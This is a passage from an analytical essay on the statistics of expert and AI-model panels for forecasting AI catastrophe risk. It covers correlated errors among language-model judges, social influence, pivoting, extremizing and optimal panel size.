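The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine judges with the same individual accuracies but independent errors should have reached about 94%. All nine models chose the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items. If each model had the same 68% chance of being right on every item, independently of the others, they would all agree on only about 31. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". They treat it as evidence of dependence only after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, which also produce agreement.

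In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober and colleagues argue that averaging is almost always better than relying on one member, unless the best member can be identified for certain. In Kohli's tests, the best single model beat the majority on two other sets of items by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. That doesn't refute their argument, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which model was best, and the best model was not the same on every set. But it shows how little a majority vote can add when the voters are this correlated. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone would have made the majority more accurate.

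Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated failures. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes labels such as company and model family as weak proxies for independence. It recommends estimating the relationships between models from their behaviour, then checking these estimates against actual failures. The professions of human panelists seem to be similarly weak proxies.

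*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models with no meaningful dependence will still agree more often than chance if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Kohli tried to adjust for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. This explained less than a seventh of the gap between 72% and 94%, and no more than about a third of the gap on any set of items. The adjustment may be too small, because the items that are hard for models aren't necessarily the ones people disagree on. Averaging can't remove shared errors whatever their cause, so the cause hardly matters when deciding how many models to add.

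Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models and provide a real example of the trade-off between accuracy and variety. Their judges had to choose the better of two responses. They compared three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the same three plus three Gemini models, and a mixture of all six with five much smaller open models:

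| Judges | Effective number, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Effective number, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| 6 leading models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| 6 leading and 5 small models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, a general test, the three leading models averaged 92% individually and the small ones 66%. The three alone beat the mixture, although its effective number was nearly three times theirs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which tests safety, the small models were almost as accurate as the leading ones (65% and 68%), and the mixture won. Hossain and colleagues credit the mixture with the highest accuracy in their introduction without mentioning the RewardBench result. Part of the mixture's advantage over the six is an artefact of scoring, because six judges can tie and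 the paper counts ties as wrong. Deciding ties by coin toss would raise the six's accuracy by at most about 2.5 points, which could close their gap with the mixture on RewardBench but not on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The main evidence on actual forecasts comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026), a preprint that tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro equates the three models to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the usual formula gives 1.18.

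Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is probably misleading, because errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated almost automatically. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two forecasters give an average of 70% to events that happen and 30% to those that don't, with each forecaster varying independently around these averages by a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.69, since both tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Human forecasters answering the same 568 questions might also have shown a high correlation. The 0.77 is still a good guide to how little you gain by asking a second or third model, but it isn't strong evidence that the models share mistakes peculiar to them.

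Much less is known about b, the correlation between AI and human errors. Spiro compared the biases of AI models and the Metaculus community by subject, using questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both overestimated the same kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology, both overestimated the probability of a "yes" by 25 percentage points on average. If this is right, AI forecasters have learned human biases from human writing and wouldn't provide much of a check on them. But five subjects is a tiny sample, and there were only 16 technology questions. On questions that resolved later, the correlation was −0.28, though the change could be due to chance.

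The community's forecasts were also much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. The models in this test are two years old, and some may have seen the answers in training, so neither figure is a good guide to how current models would do. To find out whether current models add anything to a panel, an organiser would need to test them alongside the human members on questions that resolve after the models' training.

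### Panelists who consult the same models

AI could affect a panel even if no model is a member. Suppose a hundred panelists are each typically 20 points off, with a ρ of 0.3, and they all consult one model that is also typically 20 points off and has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. Everyone then moves halfway towards the model's answer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one panelist | 20 | 16.1 |
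| ρ | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Typical error of the panel's average | 11.1 | 13.8 |

Each panelist becomes more accurate, but the panel becomes less accurate because the model, in effect, has half of the panel's votes. If half the panelists used a different model, it wouldn't help much if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, since the panel would still typically be 13.4 points off. A model that was accurate enough would be worth the loss of variety. If it were typically only 10 points off, the panel's error would fall to 9.3 points.

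Spiro looked for signs of such influence on 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers the models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, the remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that AI has no effect. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. More importantly, the later forecasts are the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and none of the three models in the study existed. Spiro also found no change in how much the community's forecasts varied between questions, but showing whether individual forecasters had become more alike would require their separate answers.

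Spiro recommends an experiment in which only some forecasters, chosen at random, get help from AI. A panel that tried this could immediately compare the spread of answers in the two groups. In the example above, the answers of people who consulted the model would be half as far apart as those of people who didn't, so their variance would be a quarter as large. The panel would have to wait until the questions resolved to find out whether the assisted group's average was also less accurate.

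## Can the way judgments are gathered and combined reduce shared error?

After choosing a panel, organisers still decide whether members see one another's answers, how members discuss them, and how to combine the answers into a single number. Each choice can increase or reduce shared error.

### Private estimates first

The easiest precaution is to collect every member's estimate before anyone sees anyone else's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density, and let them revise each answer four times. Depending on the question, the students saw nothing between rounds, the average answer of their group of twelve, or all twelve answers. Seeing other people's answers drew the estimates together and made the students more confident, but it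 didn't make the groups' averages more accurate.

Individual students probably did benefit. If the spread of answers falls and the average is no less accurate, the typical member must be closer to the truth. So each member has good reason to look at other people's answers, even if doing so doesn't help the group.

Seeing other people's forecasts can make a group's combined forecast less accurate. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. Users who had viewed more of the earlier forecasts relied less on their own information, which made their individual forecasts more accurate but the site's consensus less accurate. Because users who look at many forecasts might differ in other ways, Da and Huang also ran an experiment with the site, hiding earlier forecasts from some users at random. The consensus of these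 blind forecasts was more accurate, and the site then adopted blind forecasting for everyone.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose ten people with unrelated errors of the same typical size answer in turn, and everyone after the first submits the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the answers so far. The tenth person's typical error falls by about 45%. But the first person's estimate makes up 35% of the final average, instead of the 10% it would if everyone answered independently, and that average is only as accurate as one from 5.7 independent people.

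AI panels mostly already collect estimates before members can influence each other. AI Impacts sends its questionnaires to people individually, and the XPT asked for individual forecasts before members joined teams. This keeps the organisers from adding shared error by exposing members to each other's answers, but it doesn't correct errors that members picked up from years of reading the same things.

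### When discussion helps

Discussion can make a group more accurate even as its members' judgments become more alike. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and let them revise their estimates twice. In some groups everyone saw the answers of four others, in some one person was connected to everybody else, and in the rest members had no contact.

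The averages improved in the groups where everyone had the same number of connections, because people who started closer to the truth tended to revise their estimates less. In the groups with a central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

For example, suppose the true value is 40 and three people estimate 40, 60 and 80. If all three move halfway to their average of 60, the average stays at 60. If the accurate person stays at 40 while the person who said 80 still moves halfway to 60, the answers become 40, 60 and 70, which average 56.7. But if the person who said 80 is dominant and the others move halfway towards 80, the average rises to 70.

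Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) found a way to benefit from discussion while limiting how far any mistake can spread. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers.

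Averaging thousands of people's answers should already have removed nearly all the private error, so the four groups must have had less shared error. The groups may have thrown out wild guesses or worked out the answer from something a member knew. Because no group heard another's discussion, a bad argument in one group couldn't spread to the others.

A panel on AI catastrophe could copy this design, but the benefit might not carry over. Five people discussing the height of the Eiffel Tower can often recognise a good argument, such as an estimate based on counting floors. People agree much less about what makes a good argument for a 5% risk of extinction.

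Experiments on discussion don't all agree, either. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) reports that most tests haven't found dramatic advantages for groups that share information before judging. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants often gave wrong answers confidently, and social influence made this worse. Those who first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who began confident and wrong.

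The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines private estimates with discussion. Members first answer alone, then see the other answers and discuss them with a facilitator's help, without being asked to agree. They then give a second estimate anonymously. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes a four-year test in which 150 people, in groups of about ten, forecast world events. The test had 155 questions, but nobody answered more than 96.

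The correlation between members' answers, calculated separately for events that did and didn't happen, was effectively the same before and after discussion. Most people who changed their minds moved towards what actually happened. So discussion seems to have added information without adding much shared error. But there was no control group, so some people might have improved just by thinking about the question again.

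Members also became more confident after discussion. Those who commented more and shared more material had better accuracy scores, but their stated ranges weren't noticeably narrower. Hanea and colleagues suggest that seeing other people's ranges raised members' confidence. That would fit the Zurich experiment, where students grew more confident because others' answers looked similar.

### Two panels that didn't converge

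The XPT relied on discussion more than any other AI panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded members for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The experts and superforecasters still barely changed one another's views.

Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if members had been methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought and felt freer to do so because nobody would soon prove them wrong about the distant future. Consistent with the second explanation, the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

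The format may also have made persuasion difficult. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complex topic. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

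The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also barely changed their views. They were using the same definition of catastrophe, which Matthews (2024) reports as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", such as a population below one million for at least a million years.

This stubbornness has one advantage for the panel's average. Because the two sides kept different estimates, their errors can partly offset each other on questions where the truth lies between them. If everyone had adopted the most persuasive member's number, that person's error would have become the whole panel's error.

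People can resist the other side's arguments and still absorb their own side's. In the XPT, members first worked with others from their own side, which could have made each side more uniform even while the gap between the sides remained. Comparing the spread of judgments within each side before and after the team stage would be a first step in testing this, but a smaller spread could mean either that members had copied one another or that they had all learned something true.

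### Asking members to predict the other answers

When members share evidence, the plain average counts that evidence too heavily. Pivoting, which Palley and Soll introduced in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), is meant to correct this. Each member gives an estimate and guesses the average of everyone else's estimates. A member with unusual information will usually expect it to influence the others less, so their guess about the others stays closer to what the shared evidence suggests than their own estimate does.

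The gap between the two averages then shows which way the private evidence points. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average further in that direction by the size of the gap:

$$\text{pivoted estimate} = \bar f + (\bar f - \bar g)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average estimate and $\bar g$ is the average guess about the others.

In the earlier example of ten experts with overlapping observations, the shared evidence pointed to 50, the reports averaged 52, and the best use of all the evidence gave 57.1. Each expert bases 80% of their estimate on shared observations and 20% on private ones. Their best guess for the others' private observations is their own overall estimate, so an expert whose estimate is 52 expects the others to average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 52, or 50.4. The minimal pivot adds the difference between 52 and 50.4 to the average report, giving 53.6, which closes nearly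 a third of the gap between 52 and 57.1.

A bolder correction would work better here. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding twice the gap, which gives 55.2. To see why he stops at two, call the true value θ, the value suggested by the shared evidence s, and the share of private evidence in the panel's average a. In a large panel of people who reason well, $\bar f = s + a(\theta - s)$ and $\bar g = s + a^2(\theta - s)$. If the organiser adds ψ times the gap, the remaining error is

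$$(1-a)(1-\psi a)(\theta - s)$$

The plain average has an error of $(1-a)(\theta - s)$, and pivoting multiplies that error by $1-\psi a$. Since $a$ lies between 0 and 1, pivoting never makes the error larger if $\psi$ is no more than 2. Setting $\psi$ to $1/a$ would remove the error entirely, but an organiser rarely knows $a$. If the organiser thinks $a$ is 0.1 when it is 0.2, they will set $\psi$ to 10, and the estimate will be as far off as the plain average, in the opposite direction.

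Rilling compared the methods on twelve sets of experimental data. Both versions beat the plain average on all twelve, though not significantly on two of them. Here are four of the sets, with typical errors:

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Double pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Biased coins; everyone has some private evidence | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
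| Biased coins; informed judges share the same extra evidence | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Basketball results, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

(The errors are in calories, percentage points, percentage points and probability respectively.)

Only the last two rows show no significant improvement. The third row is probably the most relevant to AI panels, because their better-informed members may all have got their extra knowledge from the same few reports.

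Low probabilities are another difficulty for pivoting. In an appendix, Palley and Soll show that minimal pivoting on the coin task worked best when the true chance of heads was close to 50% and less well near 0% or 100%. Most panel estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are close to 0%. If a panel's average is 3% and members expect the others to average 7%, the pivoted estimate is −1%, which the organiser would have to round up to zero.

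### What the XPT did with these predictions

The XPT paid members for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, so it collected the kind of answer that pivoting requires. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, however, the institute was testing these predictions as early indicators of whose long-range forecasts are reliable. The announcement mentions no correction for shared information. The 754-page report may still contain one, but the headline figures are medians of members' own forecasts.

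The idea behind the bonuses comes from reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast, so forecasters get feedback within days on questions that may not resolve for decades. The paper recommends treating these scores warily, as a "silver standard" that should be trusted only if it also predicts real outcomes.

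Reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict the other team's median, doesn't correct shared error and could reward it. If both teams' medians are 20 points too high, a member who notices the mistake still scores better by predicting the other team's median than by giving a more accurate estimate.

According to the announcement, the XPT members who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. That doesn't necessarily make the lower estimates more accurate, because if people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone whose own view happens to be near the median will predict the median well.

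The same habit could mislead an analyst who tried pivoting on the XPT data. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. The analyst would treat these high guesses as a sign that private evidence points to a lower risk, and would lower the estimate. If the proponents were just projecting their own views onto others, there would be no such evidence and no reason to lower the estimate.

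### Making the average more extreme

For yes-or-no questions, analysts sometimes push the average probability further from 50%, which is called extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that each forecaster stays cautious because they know only part of the available information. A panel that combines its members' information should be more confident than they are individually.

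The right amount depends on how much the members share. In Kahn's model, the organiser multiplies the average log-odds by n/(1+(n−1)ρ), with ρ measured between the experts' log-odds. For ten people who all say 70% and who all started from 50%, the result is:

| ρ | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 74% |
| 1 | 70% |

An organiser who underestimates ρ will therefore turn a moderate shared opinion into near certainty.

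The starting point matters too, because the correction should move the estimate away from what people would have believed without their evidence. Suppose ten experts all give AI extinction a 3% chance, and ρ is 0.5. If they started from 50% and their evidence brought them down to 3%, extremizing lowers the estimate to 0.18%. If they started from 0.1% and their evidence brought them up to 3%, it raises the estimate to 34%. Experts on AI risk disagree deeply about the starting point, so extremizing is a poor choice for this question, though it can work well on others.

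### Why equal weights are hard to beat

With reliable estimates of every pair's error correlation, an organiser could give less weight to members who duplicate one another. But the weights are very sensitive to mistakes in ρ, and there is a formula for how much damage this does. Suppose errors are normally distributed with no constant bias and are unrelated from one question to the next. An analyst fits weights for n experts using T resolved questions. On a new question, the expected squared error is then

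$$\frac{T-1}{T-n}$$

times what it would be with the ideal weights. With 38 resolved questions, the number the XPT has so far, the penalties are:

| Experts | Increase in squared error from fitting the weights |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 106% |
| 30 | 363% |

If the experts are interchangeable, equal weights are already ideal, so fitting weights only adds error. Otherwise, fitted weights help only if the ideal weights would reduce error by more than fitting adds. With twenty experts, the ideal weights would have to cut the squared error of equal weights by more than half. Fitting would probably add even more error in the XPT, because its questions are related.

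Weighting experts by their own records takes less data, because the analyst estimates one score per person instead of one correlation per pair. Hanea and colleagues cite a check on 73 professional panels in which such weights beat equal weights on 54. Those weights came from performance on calibration questions, so an AI panel could use them for forecasts of benchmarks or revenue. To use them for forecasts of catastrophe, the organiser would have to assume that people who predict benchmarks well also predict catastrophes well, and the XPT found almost no connection between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Performance weights can also make shared error worse if the best performers all rely on the same model.

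### Using reasons to count evidence once

Asking members for their reasons may be the most direct way to find out what they share. Suppose three experts start from even odds on a claim, and all have read a report that multiplies the odds by 4. The first has also run an experiment that doubles the odds, and the second has studied a historical case that triples them. The third has only read the report.

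Their estimates are 89%, 92% and 80%, which average 87%. Treating the estimates as independent gives odds of 8 × 12 × 4 = 384 to 1, or 99.7%. Counting the report once gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 to 1, or 96%. An organiser can't tell from the three numbers alone which calculation is right, but could if each expert added a sentence about their sources.

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models this idea formally. Each expert's belief is made up of separate pieces of information, some of which other experts also have. The experts report in turn, and each sees all earlier reports. An expert who sees only probabilities can't tell which pieces have already been counted, but one who sees reasons can add only the pieces that haven't been. In the model, sharing reasons makes a group learn faster and raises the limit on how much it can learn.

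Writing good reasons takes effort, so the paper also proposes a payment scheme. A supervisor reads each report and updates a forecast. The organisers pay the supervisor for accuracy and each expert according to how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast. The supervisor must commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons, because otherwise experts could earn the same money by submitting just a number. With this commitment, honest reporting of beliefs and reasons is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can gain by departing from it alone.

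This theoretical result assumes that people reason perfectly and can identify the source of each belief. Real experts often can't, because they may have forgotten the essay that first made them worry about AI, or may not realise that two apparently separate arguments rest on the same assumption. Collecting reasons still has some practical support. In the Delphi method, a facilitator passes anonymous answers between experts over several rounds. According to Hanea and colleagues, the answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and improving accuracy seems to depend on including the experts' reasoning.

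Panels on AI have collected many of their members' reasons but have mostly used them to explain disagreement. The XPT paid participants for persuasive reasons, and LEAP's organisers sorted theirs by topic. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI risk debates from Lex Fridman's podcast, goes further by separating each side's case into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A panel could do the same with its members' answers and mark which ones depend on the same premise. It would then have to judge how strongly each premise supports the conclusion, and that judgment could itself be wrong. The published XPT and LEAP medians aren't adjusted for shared premises, so ten members who cite the same report count as much as ten who reasoned independently.

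### An error that everyone makes

Suppose the true value is 40, and everyone on a panel is 20 points too high, including in their guesses about one another. The organiser receives the same answers that an unbiased panel would give if the true value were 60. Any rule that uses only those answers must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. With pivoting, for example, the shared error adds 20 points to both averages and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the final estimate is also 20 points higher.

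Pivoting can help when the shared evidence is misleading, but only if some members have private evidence that isn't misleading in the same way. Written reasons can reveal a mistaken premise, but somebody still has to recognise the mistake, and a premise that everyone takes for granted may never be written down.

Correcting a shared error takes information from outside the panel. If a panel's benchmark forecasts have repeatedly been about 20 points too low, an organiser can add 20 points to the next one and check whether that helps. Nobody can do this for the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past estimates and outcomes to base a correction on.

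## How many people should an AI risk panel have?

An organiser has to know what a panel is for before deciding how large it should be. If the panel is estimating a quantity, ten to twenty well-chosen people usually provide most of the accuracy that averaging can offer. It can take hundreds of people to describe what a whole profession thinks, compare professions, or find arguments that few people have thought of.

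### Estimating a quantity

A panel of n people is worth n/(1+(n−1)ρ) independent experts, and its ceiling is 1/ρ. To find the size that reaches 90% of the ceiling, divide the panel's worth by 1/ρ, set the result to 0.9 and solve for n:

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}=0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{9(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

If each member is typically 20 points off, the results are:

| ρ | Panel size | Effective number of experts | Panel's typical error | Typical error of an unlimited panel |
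|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.8 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

Panels with a higher ρ need fewer members, but only because averaging helps them less. If ρ for AI catastrophe is at least 0.3, as it is in most of the evidence from other fields, there is little reason to go beyond 21 people. If ρ is 0.1, a panel of 21 is equivalent to seven independent experts, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most ten, so stopping at 21 is a moderate loss.

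Robin Hogarth's 1978 argument for about eight to twelve judges uses a similar curve with a different measure of success, the correlation between the group's average and the true values. If a typical judge's estimates have a correlation of v with the truth and r with another judge's estimates, the correlation for the average of n judges is

$$\frac{v\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

which approaches v/√r as n grows. Eight judges reach 88% of this limit if r is 0.3 and 94% if r is 0.5, while twelve reach 91% and 96%. But twelve reach only 76% if r is 0.1, so the advice depends on judges' estimates being fairly similar.

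The study of advertising forecasts at *Time* magazine shows what happens with real people. Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, had 13 staff each make 42 forecasts, then tried every possible combination of forecasters. These are the average errors, as percentages of the true figure:

| Forecasters | Average combination | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
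| 1 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| 13 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Five forecasters provided 85% of the improvement available from all thirteen. Adding three more protected against an unlucky choice of people. The worst group of eight was slightly more accurate than the average individual, whereas the worst group of five was clearly less accurate.

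The best individual easily beat the full panel, but an organiser would have had to know in advance who that would be. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* gives the example of an economist, Sohn, who forecast very well in the second half of 2005, but whose growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd.

At *Time*, an executive who had worked with the forecasters for years ranked them by how accurate he expected them to be. Weighting their forecasts based on his ranking reduced the error to below 6%, a bigger improvement than going from five people to thirteen. Nobody has a similar basis for ranking experts on AI catastrophe.

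### What the published protocols recommend

Guidelines for expert elicitation suggest similar numbers. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) reviewed 16 guidelines, including Cooke's Classical Model (which weights experts by their answers to calibration questions), the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the IDEA protocol and guidance from the European Food Safety Authority. Panel size was one of the few subjects on which the guidelines agreed, and they recommended five to ten experts. Bojke and colleagues took agreement between guidelines as a sign of best practice, and recommended at least five experts for health care. However, they found little empirical support for most choices in elicitation. The agreement on five to ten experts is also weaker evidence if the guidelines borrowed from one another.

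Their longer report on the same project, *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), gives diminishing returns as the reason for using five to ten experts with SHELF or the Classical Model. It also cites a study by Budescu and Chen, who found that panels of three to sixteen experts performed best and that about six was optimal. The report adds that a panel needs more than six if the experts' knowledge overlaps.

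This seems to contradict the 90% rule, under which more correlated panels can be smaller. The difference is in the target. The number of people needed to equal m independent experts is

$$n=\frac{m(1-\rho)}{1-m\rho}$$

The more experts' judgments overlap, the more people a panel needs to reach a given accuracy. To be as accurate as three independent experts, a panel needs four people if ρ is 0.1, six if it is 0.2 and 21 if it is 0.3. If ρ is one third or more, no panel is large enough.

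Very small panels are also risky under the Classical Model because they may not include any well-calibrated experts. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) plots the calibration scores of 322 experts from earlier studies, and 73% of the scores fall below the usual threshold for good calibration. If 27% of candidates are well calibrated, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of ten has a 96% chance. The true chances are probably lower, because members of the same panel answer the same calibration questions and tend to score poorly together.

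Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, recommend at least six experts and report that the benefit of adding more starts to fall after twelve. They say the upper figure rests on the "feeling" of a group of practitioners. None of these protocols is specifically about AI, and they mostly concern quantities experts know something about from observation, such as how often a treatment works.

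### Describing what a profession thinks

A survey of AI researchers can also aim to find out what AI researchers believe, whether or not they are right. Ordinary sampling theory then applies. If a share p of a random sample of n people agrees with a statement, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share of 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points with 100 respondents, ±5 with 339 (the size of LEAP's expert panel) and ±2.5 with 1,580 (the number in AI Impacts' latest survey). The formula for this margin doesn't include the error correlation, ρ, because the quantity being estimated is now the profession's opinion. If half of all researchers hold a belief because they read the same misleading essay, an accurate survey should report 50%.

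These margins assume that respondents are a random sample, and AI surveys only partly meet that condition. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues mostly invited everyone who met their criteria and sampled at random only from some of the larger lists. Many of the people they invited declined. AI Impacts heard back from about one in ten of the people it invited.

Suppose half of a profession is worried about AI, and 12% of the worried people reply to a survey, compared with 8% of the others. The survey will then find that 60% are worried. This ten-point error is four times the stated margin of error for 1,580 respondents. Sending more invitations would shrink that margin but not the ten-point error.

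An even more serious mistake is to read a survey's margin of error as a margin for the risk itself. The five test-score forecasts from earlier averaged 60, with a variance of 67.6, and the true score was 40. Suppose a survey finds the same average and variance among a random sample of 1,580 researchers. The 95% interval for the average is

$$60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{67.6}{1580}} = 60 \pm 0.4$$

This interval means that if every researcher in the profession had answered, their average would probably be between 59.6 and 60.4, not that the score will probably fall in that range. With 100 respondents the interval would be 60 ± 1.6, so the larger survey is more precise, but its answer is still 20 points too high.

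In LEAP's survey, 23% of experts correctly expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by 2030. If the respondents were a random sample, that figure would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points. The survey could therefore have measured expert opinion very well and still have been a poor guide to the benchmark.

### Comparing groups and finding rare arguments

Larger panels are easier to justify for comparisons between groups. Any error the whole panel shares affects both groups equally and cancels out, so much of the remaining error is specific to individual panelists and shrinks as more people join.

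Comparing two groups takes more people than organisers might expect. LEAP has 68 economists and 119 policy experts. If they were random samples and about half of each group agreed with a statement, the margin of error on the difference between them would be ±15 percentage points. Each group would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points, such as 45% against 55%. For numerical forecasts, detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation would take the same number.

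Murphy and colleagues found small differences between LEAP's four professions. A comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a modest gap on any one question, but a gap in the same direction on many questions would be much harder to miss. The result is therefore better evidence against a general difference in outlook than against differences on particular subjects.

A larger panel is also more likely to include someone who knows an unusual argument. If a share p of a field knows the argument, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen members knows it is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. For an argument known to 2% of the field, this chance is 22% with twelve people and 80% with eighty. Reaching 95% requires 149 people, or 299 if only 1% of the field knows the argument.

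These people help only if the organisers ask for reasons and read the answers, since a median would hide what one person in fifty knows. A small panel that does this can also bring out unusual views. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions often vary more than official risk assessments suggest. The study recorded views that only one or a few experts held, such as the ethical case for banning the chemicals before harm was fully proven.

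### Other reasons for a large panel

Chance can easily give a small panel an unrepresentative mixture of views. Suppose a field is split evenly between the two camps from the adversarial collaboration, whose median estimates of an existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. A random panel of twelve has a 15% chance of splitting nine to three or more unevenly. If every member gave their camp's median estimate, a panel with nine members from the more concerned camp would have an average of 15% and a median of 20%. With only three, the average would be 5% and the median 0.12%. A panel of several hundred would almost never be this lopsided, but an organiser who knows about the two camps could also prevent the imbalance in a panel of twelve by inviting six people from each.

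Large panels also make it easier to learn from members' forecasting records. LEAP mixes short-range and long-range questions partly to find out whether the most accurate members have different views about the distant future. With only twelve members, chance could produce a correlation between accuracy and long-range beliefs of up to about 0.57 in either direction, even if the two were unrelated. With 339 members, that limit falls to about 0.11.

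Organisers of long projects also have to allow for dropouts. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. An organiser who wanted 21 experts at the end would have to start with about 43 if 51% dropped out, as in the XPT.

Panel size may also affect legitimacy. A government might take a survey of 1,580 researchers more seriously than a meeting of twelve, even if the two were equally accurate. But Knol and colleagues emphasize balance. They say that when the stakes are high or a wide community has to accept the results, the panel should fairly represent opposing views and its members should preferably not be strongly committed to one outcome.

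### What the money could buy instead

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys. If all 339 took part every month, this would cost about $678,000 a year, before accuracy prizes and staff costs. Paying 21 experts would cost $42,000. If ρ is 0.3 and each expert is typically 20 points off, adding the other 318 would reduce the panel's typical error from 11.5 points to 11.0.

The usual reply is that an AI catastrophe would be so costly that even a tiny gain in accuracy is worth paying for. There is something to this. If each squared point of error costs L and each expert costs c, the total cost is lowest when

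$$n=\sqrt{\frac{L(1-\rho)s^2}{c}}$$

where s² is one expert's average squared error. For an s² of 400, a ρ of 0.5, an L of £1 and a c of £2, the best size is ten. If mistakes cost a hundred times as much, it rises to a hundred.

But the formula assumes that the organiser can spend money only on more experts. In this example, cutting the shared part of the squared error by a tenth would reduce the total squared error more than going from ten experts to a hundred.

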